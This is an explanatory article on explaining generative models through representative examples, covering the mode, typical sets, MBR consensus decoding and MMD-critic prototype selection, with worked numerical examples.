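# Explaining generative models by representative examples, and where such explanations mislead

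## Generative models and explanation by example

A generative model is a computer model, such as an image generator or chatbot, that has learned a probability distribution over images, text or other data. It can draw new samples from this distribution, which are called its outputs. The model encodes the distribution in its parameters, which are millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the distribution directly from them. So people who want to know what a model has learned often look at a few examples, which may be its outputs, its training images, or images from elsewhere that they have run through it. How well a few examples represent the whole distribution depends on how the model produces its outputs and where the examples come from.

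*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) contrasts generative with discriminative modelling. A discriminative model learns to predict one thing from another, such as which digit a picture shows from its pixels. A generative model learns how all the variables vary together, which for a picture means all its pixels. The true distribution is unknown, and only a finite set of samples from it is available. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as adjusting the model's parameters to reduce an estimate of the gap between its distribution and the data's.

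For example, *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) trained a model on 4,000 zeros, and no other digits, from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. If training goes well, the model produces new zeros, with round, narrow and slanted ones in roughly the same proportions as in the training set.

### The variational autoencoder

The zeros model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image, which has 784 pixels in MNIST, and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each position j in a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector. The model then draws the vector at random, using zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise. Because the randomness comes from εⱼ, outside the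 encoder, training can still adjust μ and σ by following the slope of the loss. The decoder turns the latent vector back into an image.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss(x) = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded image lies from the original. In the second part, q(z|x) is the normal distribution that the encoder assigns to image x, and p(z) is the prior, a distribution over latent vectors that the designer fixes in advance, usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every position. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution departs from the second, and it is zero only when the two coincide. For a Gaussian encoder it has an exact formula, which *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives in this form:

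KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1 )

Kingma and Welling write the KL divergence term with the opposite sign because they maximise their objective rather than minimise a loss. For a single latent dimension, the divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is about 2.3, of which 2.0 comes from the shifted mean and the rest from the narrower spread.

Ideally, training would raise the log-probability of each training image, but computing it requires summing over every possible latent vector, which is infeasible. Training instead minimizes a loss whose negative is a lower bound on that log-probability. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that the bound falls short by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of latent vectors given the image. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the reconstruction part of the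 loss is, up to a constant, the squared error divided by twice that variance. The variance therefore sets how heavily the loss penalizes pixel errors relative to misplaced latent vectors.

The loss needs both parts. Without the KL part, the encoder could map each image of a zero to its own narrow region, far from the others, and points between the regions would not decode to sensible images. If the KL part dominates completely, the encoder returns the prior for every image, and the latent vector carries no information. Huang and colleagues read a low KL as a sign that an image fits the model well, but the formula by itself does not support that reading, because the KL is also low in this second case.

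The model generates an image by decoding a latent vector drawn from the prior. The encoder is not used, as Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate*. It is still useful for explanation because it accepts any image of the right size, including one of a seven.

### GANs, diffusion models and language models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns a random latent vector into an image, through a network called the generator, but it has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and updating the generator so that the discriminator errs more often. After training, the discriminator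 is discarded, and the generator turns a new latent vector into an image in a single pass. Neither training nor generation involves computing the probability of an image under the model.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The network is trained on real images mixed with Gaussian noise. Given a noisy image xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε and the step number t, it predicts the noise ε that was mixed with the real image x₀. The factor ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. Generation starts at that last step and works backward. At each step, the sampler uses the predicted noise to compute a slightly cleaner image and usually adds a little fresh noise. In latent diffusion, the whole process runs on a latent vector, which a decoder then turns into an image.

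A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampler draws one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The same principle applies beyond text. PixelCNN, an earlier model, generated images pixel by pixel and could have produced handwritten zeros.

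It matters for explanation whether a model can take a given item as input and whether it can compute that item's probability. A language model can do both, and the probability it computes is exact. A VAE's encoder accepts the item, and the model gives a lower bound on its log-probability. With a diffusion model, one can add noise to any image and measure how well the network predicts that noise. A GAN defines no explicit probability, and its generator accepts only latent vectors, so testing an outside image requires first searching for a latent vector whose output resembles it.

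### Two measures of closeness

Mean squared error (MSE) measures how much two images differ by averaging the squared differences between matching pixels. Huang and colleagues use it to compare an image with its reconstruction. It is a crude measure because shifting a zero sideways by a few pixels can produce a large error, though any reader would call the two zeros the same.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. One runs every image through Inception, an image classifier, and keeps a list of numbers that the network computes before it reaches its answer. For each set, one then calculates the average list and the covariances, which measure how the numbers vary together. FID grows with the distance between the two averages and the mismatch between the two sets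 of covariances, so a lower FID means the image sets are more similar by these measures. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

However, FID compares only the averages and covariances of Inception features, and very different sets of images can share both. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimised 512 images until their feature averages and covariances approached those of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. The photographs' score is high partly because 512 is a small sample. On CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, Chen found an FID of 24.3 between two batches of 2,000 real images and 1.99 between two batches of 25,000. An FID is therefore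 almost impossible to interpret without its sample size and a baseline comparing real images with real images. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) also argues that Inception's training for recognition makes its features insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice at once.

### What explanation by example is

In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) define explanation by example as explanation in the form of a data point or part of one. They report user studies in which people did better with examples than with several other formats, and they connect this with the everyday habit of explaining things by giving examples.

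Such explanations differ in scope and in when they are introduced. A local explanation accounts for one result, such as why a classifier called a picture a six, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model without changing it. Other explanations are built into the model, as in a classifier that decides by comparing each new picture with a few stored ones. The method of Huang and colleagues is global and post-hoc. One practical reason they give for working post-hoc is that the companies that own many of the most widely used models do not give outsiders access to the training.

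Most of these ideas were developed for classifiers and depend on labels. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual example as the nearest example to which the model gives a different prediction. This definition doesn't apply to the zeros model, because that model predicts no label. One sample is a narrow zero that leans to the right, and the next is a wide, upright one. Both are valid, since there is no single correct output.

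The difficulty remains with prompts. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ask what in a prompt leads a language model to produce text with a certain trait. The output is a whole document, so "a different output" could mean almost anything. The same prompt also gives different text from one run to the next, so the output could have changed without any edit to the prompt, and asking which edit would have changed it is not useful. They therefore apply a classifier to the output, for toxicity, political leaning or sentiment, and measure how editing the prompt shifts the classifier's results over many runs.

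That seems right, but it brings labels back only for a trait that someone has already named and can detect reliably. Representative examples are most appealing when a person does not yet know what to look for in a model.

Explanations are also harder to check for generative models than for classifiers. Labelled data provide a measure such as accuracy for a classifier, but Huang and colleagues note that there may be no benchmark for generated images, sound or text. Meanwhile, demand for explanation has grown. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, attributes this partly to users who now steer the models themselves and must check fluent output that may be false.

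### Where the examples come from

Poché and colleagues restrict their survey to training examples because, they argue, generated examples may be implausible and producing them means using one model to explain another. This objection is much weaker for a generative model, because its outputs are what needs explaining and an implausible output is evidence about the model.

Outputs show what the model produces and roughly how often. A few hundred generated zeros are enough to show whether slanted zeros are common or whether all the zeros have the same thickness. They do not show where a shape came from. They also tend to miss rare behaviour, since an output that occurs once in 100,000 draws will almost certainly not be among the first few hundred.

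Training data can show what a model learned from and, with much more computation, which training images influenced a given output. Without that extra computation, the examples are not connected to the model, so a summary of the 4,000 zeros describes only the dataset. Poché and colleagues observe that most methods for choosing prototypes, a few examples meant to summarise a distribution, don't use the model. Such methods would give identical explanations for two VAEs trained on the same zeros, even if one was good and the other decoded every latent vector to the same blur.

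Outside instances show how the model handles content it did not generate. Huang and colleagues ran the rest of MNIST's training images through their VAE, around 54,000 digits from one to nine and about 2,000 unused zeros. They call any instance used this way an anchor. The decoder turned some of the other digits into images that looked like zeros. The model's own outputs could not have shown this, because they are generated from random latent vectors and have no original to compare with. The findings depend on the pool of candidates from which the examples come, so a pool without ones would not have shown how this model handles a one.

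An explanation can also combine generated outputs with training examples. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues printed a grid of GAN outputs and placed the nearest training image beside each output at the edge, to show that the network had not memorised its data. The caption adds that the outputs are "fair random draws, not cherry-picked", which readers could not tell from the grid alone.

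## The most likely, the typical and the most agreed-upon output

The "most representative output" of a generative model can mean four things. The mode is the output to which the model gives the highest probability, or the highest density when outputs vary continuously, as images do. A typical output is any member of the typical set, the region where nearly all of the model's samples fall. The average is the mean of many outputs, computed pixel by pixel for images. The consensus output is the one most similar, on average, to the model's other outputs.

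All four are roughly the same for a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, such as the height of a generated zero. They can differ greatly for a picture with hundreds of pixels or a text with hundreds of words, and the mode may be an output the model almost never produces.

### A coin and a Gaussian

Suppose a model generates sequences of 100 coin tosses, with a 90% chance of heads on each toss. The most likely single sequence, or mode, is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they make up 13% of all runs. Runs with between 84 and 96 heads make up 97%. The mode is therefore a misleading example, because it is rare and wrongly suggests that the coin never lands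 tails. The average is also a poor example, because it has nine-tenths of a head at every toss, which no actual sequence can have.

Information theory makes "typical" precise through the quantity −log₂ p(x), which is large when an output is improbable. For 100 heads it is 15.2 bits, and for a run with 90 heads it is 46.9 bits. The average over all runs, called the entropy, is also 46.9 bits. An output is typical when its own value lies close to the entropy. The textbook definition, which Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, adopt, covers sequences of N draws:

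| −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy of one draw and ε is a small tolerance. When N is large enough, the sequences that satisfy this condition have a total probability above 1 − ε. A run of 100 heads fails the condition because it is too probable.

The same thing happens with continuous outputs. A Gaussian in d dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction has its highest density at the origin, and the density falls with the distance r in proportion to e^(−r²/2). For d = 100, the density at distance 10 is lower than at the origin by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Yet more than 99% of samples lie between distances 8 and 12, close to √d = 10, because there is far more volume at those distances than near the origin. A thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹, so between distance 1 and distance 10 the volume of the shell grows by a factor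 of 10⁹⁹, while the density falls by a factor of only about 3 × 10²¹. Beyond a distance of about 10, the density falls faster than the volume grows. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian over images whose mean is a uniform grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but no sample ever looks like it.

VAEs and GANs usually draw their latent vectors from such a Gaussian. If the vector has 100 positions, the model almost never draws one near the origin, so decoding the origin to get the model's "central" zero may produce an image unlike its normal output. With two positions this is much less of a problem, because about 12% of draws fall within half a unit of the origin.

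### The empty translation

Finding the mode of a language model is hard because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Translation systems have usually used beam search, which builds a sentence from left to right and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step, so it can miss the mode.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty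 one. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 with a beam of ten and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses kept its translations usable.

Three other models ranked the empty translation first for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. This happened more often with longer sentences, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the most likely translation was almost always empty. When translations shorter than a quarter of the source were excluded, many of the most likely remaining ones were still far too short, at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models don't properly account for whether a translation conveys the source's content.

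Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that a bad mode does not prove that the model is bad. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each input sentence. On held-out text from the training domain, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word statistics, while beam search outputs were usually too short. For more than a third of the held-out English–German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. When probability is spread this thinly, even the most likely output can have a tiny share of the total.

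*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a tiny fraction of bad training examples can make a bad output the most likely one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples have one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the bad outputs rank first only if ε exceeds one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the bad outputs rank first as soon as ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would be more than enough, and a person reading samples would almost certainly never see a bad output.

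Noise can also make the mode look better than the model's usual output. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. As with the coin, the most probable output is atypical. It has no errors, while nearly every sample has about ten. Showing only the mode would suggest that the model never makes spelling errors.

The same group used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's mode for each of 1,000 instructions. The mode of this 2023 language model was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions further trained on complete answers. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with one right answer. This fits the calculation, since the probability is split among fewer good outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also reports that when an instruction-trained model's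 mode isn't empty, it is usually good. Newer models may have empty modes less often, but the calculation applies to any model of open-ended text whose training data contain a little repetitive noise.

So the mode is poor evidence that a model's translations are generally too short, and the samples suggest they are not. But one blank in 1,000 is probably still more than a competent translator would produce, and the samples had other faults. On English–German news, single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 34.9.

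### The likeliest images

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) examines the images in the regions where a diffusion model's density is highest. Its sampler starts from noise and removes it in the ordinary way down to a chosen noise level, then follows a path with no added randomness toward the most likely clean image given the noisy one. The path reaches that image exactly only if the data are Gaussian, so for photographs it is an approximation. Even so, on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the sampler's image.

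When the switch came with a lot of noise left, the sampler returned blank images. With a moderate amount left it returned cartoon-like drawings, and with little left it returned blurry pictures. The models' training data contained photographs of faces, churches and everyday objects, but no cartoons.

The group then blurred real photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by its compressed file size. That figure probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs, because most of the images were deliberately blurred, some extremely. The direction still makes sense, because fine detail is like the tails in the coin example. Nearly every photograph has some, but any particular arrangement of it is improbable, so an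 image without it has a higher likelihood.

*Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary diffusion samples come mostly from high-density regions. This need not contradict the previous result, because the paper measured density among the features that an image classifier computes, where a high value means that many images of the same class have similar features. A common view of a common kind of dog scores high by this measure, whatever its pixel density. Sehwag and colleagues chose it because the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did not match other measures of how unusual an image is, or human judgement.

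Pixel density is also a flawed guide to what is representative because it depends on how the image is encoded. If the pixels store the logarithm of brightness rather than brightness itself, the model can produce the same pictures equally often and still rank them differently by density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes to Le Lan and Dinh the argument that this dependence also explains the strange rankings in the next experiments. Texts don't have this problem, since each text has an actual probability.

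### Foreign images and the typicality test

Likelihood does not reliably measure how well an image fits a model, because images unlike the training data can score higher than images like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model built from reversible steps that allow an exact calculation of density. They trained it on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

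The same thing happened with PixelCNN and a VAE, and when a model trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not rank CIFAR-10 images above them. The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number.

Because of that last fact, Nalisnick and colleagues suspected in their 2019 paper that the house numbers, like the grey picture, lie in a region of high density outside the typical set. They proposed a test that rejects images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The test first averages −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy, then computes the same average over a batch of new images. If the two averages differ by more than they do for 99% of batches resampled from held-out training data, the test rejects the new batch as foreign.

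With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. It wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of real CIFAR-10 images. When Glow was trained on ImageNet instead, the test flagged only 2% of two-image CIFAR-10 batches and 74% of 25-image batches. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only about 1% of batches of NotMNIST letters, even with 25 images per batch, because the letters and the clothing had almost the same likelihoods. The test compares only average likelihoods, so it will pass any foreign images whose average matches that of the training data.

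*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) raises the more basic objection that nobody has established that samples gather in the typical set for a general distribution of single images. The guarantee holds for independent draws and some other well-behaved cases. The paper also describes an outlier that defeats a distance-based test in the Gaussian example. The outlier is a vector made by repeating one pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. It lies at exactly √d from the origin, where a sample should lie, but a Gaussian would practically never produce that pattern.

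Their experiments on single images compared one-sided and two-sided tests by AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. With a PixelCNN-type model of CIFAR-10, treating only low likelihood as foreign scored 0.16 on house numbers, far worse than guessing. Treating both very low and very high likelihood as foreign raised this to 0.69 but lowered the score on celebrity photographs from 0.88 to 0.77. A plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels failed in the same way as the neural network, scoring 0.02 on house numbers, so the odd rankings need not mean that the network learned its data badly.

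Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) reviews rival explanations based on the entropy of the data and itself points to intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways images can vary. *Resultant* (2024) cites work that rejects the typical-set explanation and calls for more study of errors in the models' density estimates. Even with the cause unsettled, a high likelihood does not show that an image resembles what the model produces, and a typical likelihood is only weak evidence that it does.

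### Choosing the consensus output

Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) avoids ranking outputs by probability. It looks for the output that agrees best, on average, with everything else the model might have produced. Eikema and Aziz write the practical version as

y* = the candidate h that maximises (1/S) Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

where y₁ to y_S are samples from the model and u is a similarity score. One draws a number of outputs, scores every candidate against every sample, averages each candidate's scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. The name comes from decision theory, where the "risk" of a choice is its expected loss, in this case its expected dissimilarity.

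Suppose a translation model returns these four outputs for one sentence:

- A: "the train leaves at noon"
- B: "the train departs at noon"
- C: "the train leaves at midday"
- D: an empty output

Let the similarity of two outputs be twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. A and B share four words, so their similarity is 8/10.

| | A | B | C | D | Average with the others |
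|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 0 | 0.47 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

A is the consensus output. Each output appears once, so counting them cannot separate the empty output from the rest, but its similarity to the others puts it last. (The formula also compares each output with itself, which adds the same amount to every row.)

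Eikema and Aziz found that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with 30 samples per sentence had an average METEOR score of 28.8 on the test sets, against 22.4 for single samples and 28.6 for beam search. MBR did better than beam search on average for Sinhala and Nepali but worse for German, at 34.4 against 37.1. The follow-up paper, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021), reports that quality kept improving as the number of samples rose from 30 to 405. Beam search tends to get worse with more searching because it comes closer to the mode, which is a bad translation.

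Using more samples takes much more computation, since 405 outputs require 164,025 comparisons. But the candidates can differ from the samples used to score them. Eikema and Aziz got better results with 1,005 candidates and 100 scoring samples, which required about 100,000 comparisons. For an explanation, the scoring samples matter most because they stand in for the model's distribution. If they come from beam search, the selected output reflects the consensus of beam search outputs, not of the model's distribution.

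A consensus output chosen in this way is one the model produced. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) drops that restriction, translating outputs into a structure suited to the task and computing the best response there. That response may well suit a user who wants a good answer, but as an example of the model's behaviour it has the same weakness as the average, because it may match none of the outputs.

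### The choice of similarity measure

The most agreed-upon output depends on how agreement is defined. If two runs of the biased coin are similar when they match at many positions, the most agreed-upon output is 100 heads, the same as the mode. That sequence matches another run at 90 positions on average, while a run with 90 heads matches at 82. If two runs are similar when they contain about the same number of heads, the most agreed-upon output is a run with 90 heads.

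The strictest measure gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for everything else. A candidate's average score is then the model's probability of producing it, so MBR picks the mode, even when the mode is an empty translation. Self-consistency, a looser version of this rule, is common with language models. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and the user keeps the most frequent answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) shows that this is MBR with a measure that compares only the final answers. The most frequent answer may represent the model well even if the reasoning printed with it does not.

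The measure used to choose an output also biases the choice. Bertsch and colleagues report that MBR with BLEU favours short sentences. MBR with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, produces more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. An example chosen with COMET could therefore suggest that a model often gets dates wrong when the selection method caused the error.

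### Outputs that form two groups

Consensus is most misleading when the outputs fall into separate groups. Suppose seven generated zeros slant by 0, 2, 4, 10, 16, 18 and 20 degrees. If similarity falls with the squared difference in slant, the zero at 10 degrees ranks first, although it belongs to neither group. If similarity instead counts only zeros within 2 degrees, the zeros at 2 and 18 degrees tie for first and the one at 10 degrees ranks last.

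*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example of this in text. A customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Most outputs follow the instruction, but standard MBR selects one that mixes some steps with a line for an email, because it has something in common with both the troubleshooting outputs and the email outputs.

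To measure how often this happens, the researchers built 3,000 sets totalling 350,000 responses, with known groups in each set. The responses in a set differed in emotion, in format, or in whether they informed, asked, requested or offered. They then checked whether the overall winner was also the winner within its own group. It was in only 36.3% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48.3% with another. The sets contained equal numbers of each kind of response, which real models rarely produce, so the rates may differ in practice.

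One remedy is to sort the outputs into groups first and apply MBR only within the largest group. This raised the two rates by 37 and 28 percentage points. Another remedy is to ignore similarities below a threshold, which helped less on these sets. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, an automated judge preferred 76.3% of single-turn answers to GPT-4o's without the threshold and 90% with it. In longer conversations, the share fell from 71.3% to 70%.

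Choosing from the largest group is a sensible way to get one good answer but a poor way to show what the model does, because it hides every other group, even one that makes up 45% of the outputs. Eikema and colleagues note that a compromise can sometimes be the right choice, for example when it states that the answer could be either of two things. Otherwise, a model with two kinds of output needs at least two examples.

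## Prototypes and criticisms: choosing a few examples to stand for many

Several examples can show that a model's outputs fall into separate groups, but only if the examples differ from one another. The ten outputs most similar to all the rest may be near-copies of one picture, so it is better to choose the examples as a set. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed a method for this, MMD-critic, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* The method first picks prototypes, which together summarise a pool of candidates, and then criticisms, which are items the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues include criticisms because, they argue, people over-generalise when they see only typical cases.

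### How MMD-critic works

Suppose a model has generated eight zeros, which slant by 0, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12 and 22 degrees. They form a group of four, a group of three and one zero on its own, and we have room to show two of the eight.

MMD-critic starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ ‖x − y‖²)

The similarity is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly it falls. With γ = 1/4 and distances in degrees, two zeros one degree apart have a similarity of 0.78. The similarity is 0.37 at two degrees and 0.02 at four.

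The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to measure how much two sets differ. For a pool of n items x and a set of m prototypes s, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the pool, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many items in the pool, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper, calls the second and third terms relevancy and redundancy. If the prototypes were the whole pool, MMD² would be zero. Unlike FID, MMD with a Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples.

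A large pool has too many possible sets to try them all. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten images from 4,000, for example. MMD-critic therefore chooses greedily, starting with the single item that gives the lowest MMD² and then repeatedly adding the item that lowers it most in combination with those already chosen.

The first pick among the eight zeros is the one at 3 degrees, because it has the highest average similarity to the pool, at 0.33. The zero at 2 degrees has nearly as high an average, but it is so similar to the first pick that adding it would help little. The second pick is therefore the zero at 11 degrees, which lowers MMD² from 0.59 to 0.11, and no other pair gives a lower value.

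Greedy choice does not always find the best set, but a theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score, where the score is the amount by which the second and third terms reduce MMD². The theorem applies if adding a prototype never lowers the score and helps less as the set grows. According to Jitkrittum, the paper proves that these conditions hold for kernels in which the similarity between any two different items is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). This limit is 1/621 for eight zeros, far below the 0.78 similarity between our neighbours, and about 1 in 64 billion for 4,000 images. With a kernel that narrow, every image resembles only itself and all sets of the same size score almost the same, so the guarantee covers cases where the choice hardly matters. Greedy choice may still work well with wider kernels, as it did here, but this proof doesn't show it.

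To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares an item's average similarity to the pool with its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, sⱼ)

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent this part of the pool, and a negative value means they over-represent it. MMD-critic selects items with a large value of either sign. It also adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, a term that falls sharply when two criticisms are alike.

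For our zeros, the values are 0.134 at 0 degrees and 0.125 at 22 degrees, so these two become the criticisms. The zeros at 4, 10 and 12 degrees are close behind in magnitude, at about −0.12, because each lies right next to a prototype and the prototypes over-represent the area immediately around them.

Whether an item is a criticism depends on how many prototypes there are. If we ask for three prototypes, MMD-critic adds the zero at 0 degrees, which was previously the top criticism. The lone zero at 22 degrees is still not a prototype, and it becomes the top criticism.

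On photographs of dogs from ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. One reviewer for NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, objected that choosing criticisms looks like ordinary outlier selection and that the experiments did not compare it with any outlier method. The objection is fair for the zero at 22 degrees, which any outlier detector would find. But if a large group of outputs has no prototype, its members can become criticisms even though they are not outliers. Kim and colleagues listed a comparison with outlier methods as future work. In their pilot study, people sorted images best with both prototypes and criticisms, but the study did not test outlier methods.

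Another limitation is that all prototypes count equally. A reader cannot tell from the pair at 3 and 11 degrees which group is larger. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduces a successor method, ProtoDash, that gives each prototype its own weight. The weights also remove the need for the extra conditions on the kernel, but the method then has only a weaker form of the property that the 63% guarantee relies on.

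### Coverage and spread give different answers

Two older selection rules use only distances. The k-center rule picks k items so that the largest distance from any item to its nearest pick is as small as possible. The k-dispersion rule picks k items so that the smallest distance between any two picks is as large as possible. For two picks from the eight zeros, the results are:

| Rule | Picks | MMD² | Largest distance to nearest pick | Distance between picks |
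|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 3° and 11° | 0.11 | 11° | 8° |
| k-center | 4° and 22° | 0.37 | 8° | 18° |
| k-dispersion | 0° and 22° | 0.45 | 11° | 22° |

Each rule's picks are best by its own measure. To bring every zero within 8 degrees of a pick, k-center must pick the zero at 22 degrees, because its nearest neighbour is 10 degrees away. The other pick must then cover both groups, and 4 degrees is the best compromise. With only two picks, k-dispersion takes the two extremes. MMD-critic leaves out the lone zero because that zero is only one-eighth of the pool.

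The rules also differ in how much a single odd output matters. If we remove the zero at 22 degrees, MMD-critic's prototypes do not change, but k-center switches to 2 degrees and any one of 10, 11 and 12, and k-dispersion switches to 0 and 12. If the model instead produced a thousand more zeros at exactly 3 degrees, k-center and k-dispersion would pick the same outputs, since they ignore how often each output occurs.

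The k-center rule suits someone who wants every item in the pool to be close to an example, and k-dispersion suits someone who wants to see the pool's range. Neither shows what the model usually does. Huang and colleagues apply both rules to anchors, where frequency matters less because people, not the model, assembled the pool.

### From a dataset to a model's outputs

The simplest way to apply MMD-critic to a generative model, and not just to its training data, is to select prototypes and criticisms from a few thousand of the model's outputs. The prototypes then summarise what the model produces, and the criticisms show outputs that this summary misses.

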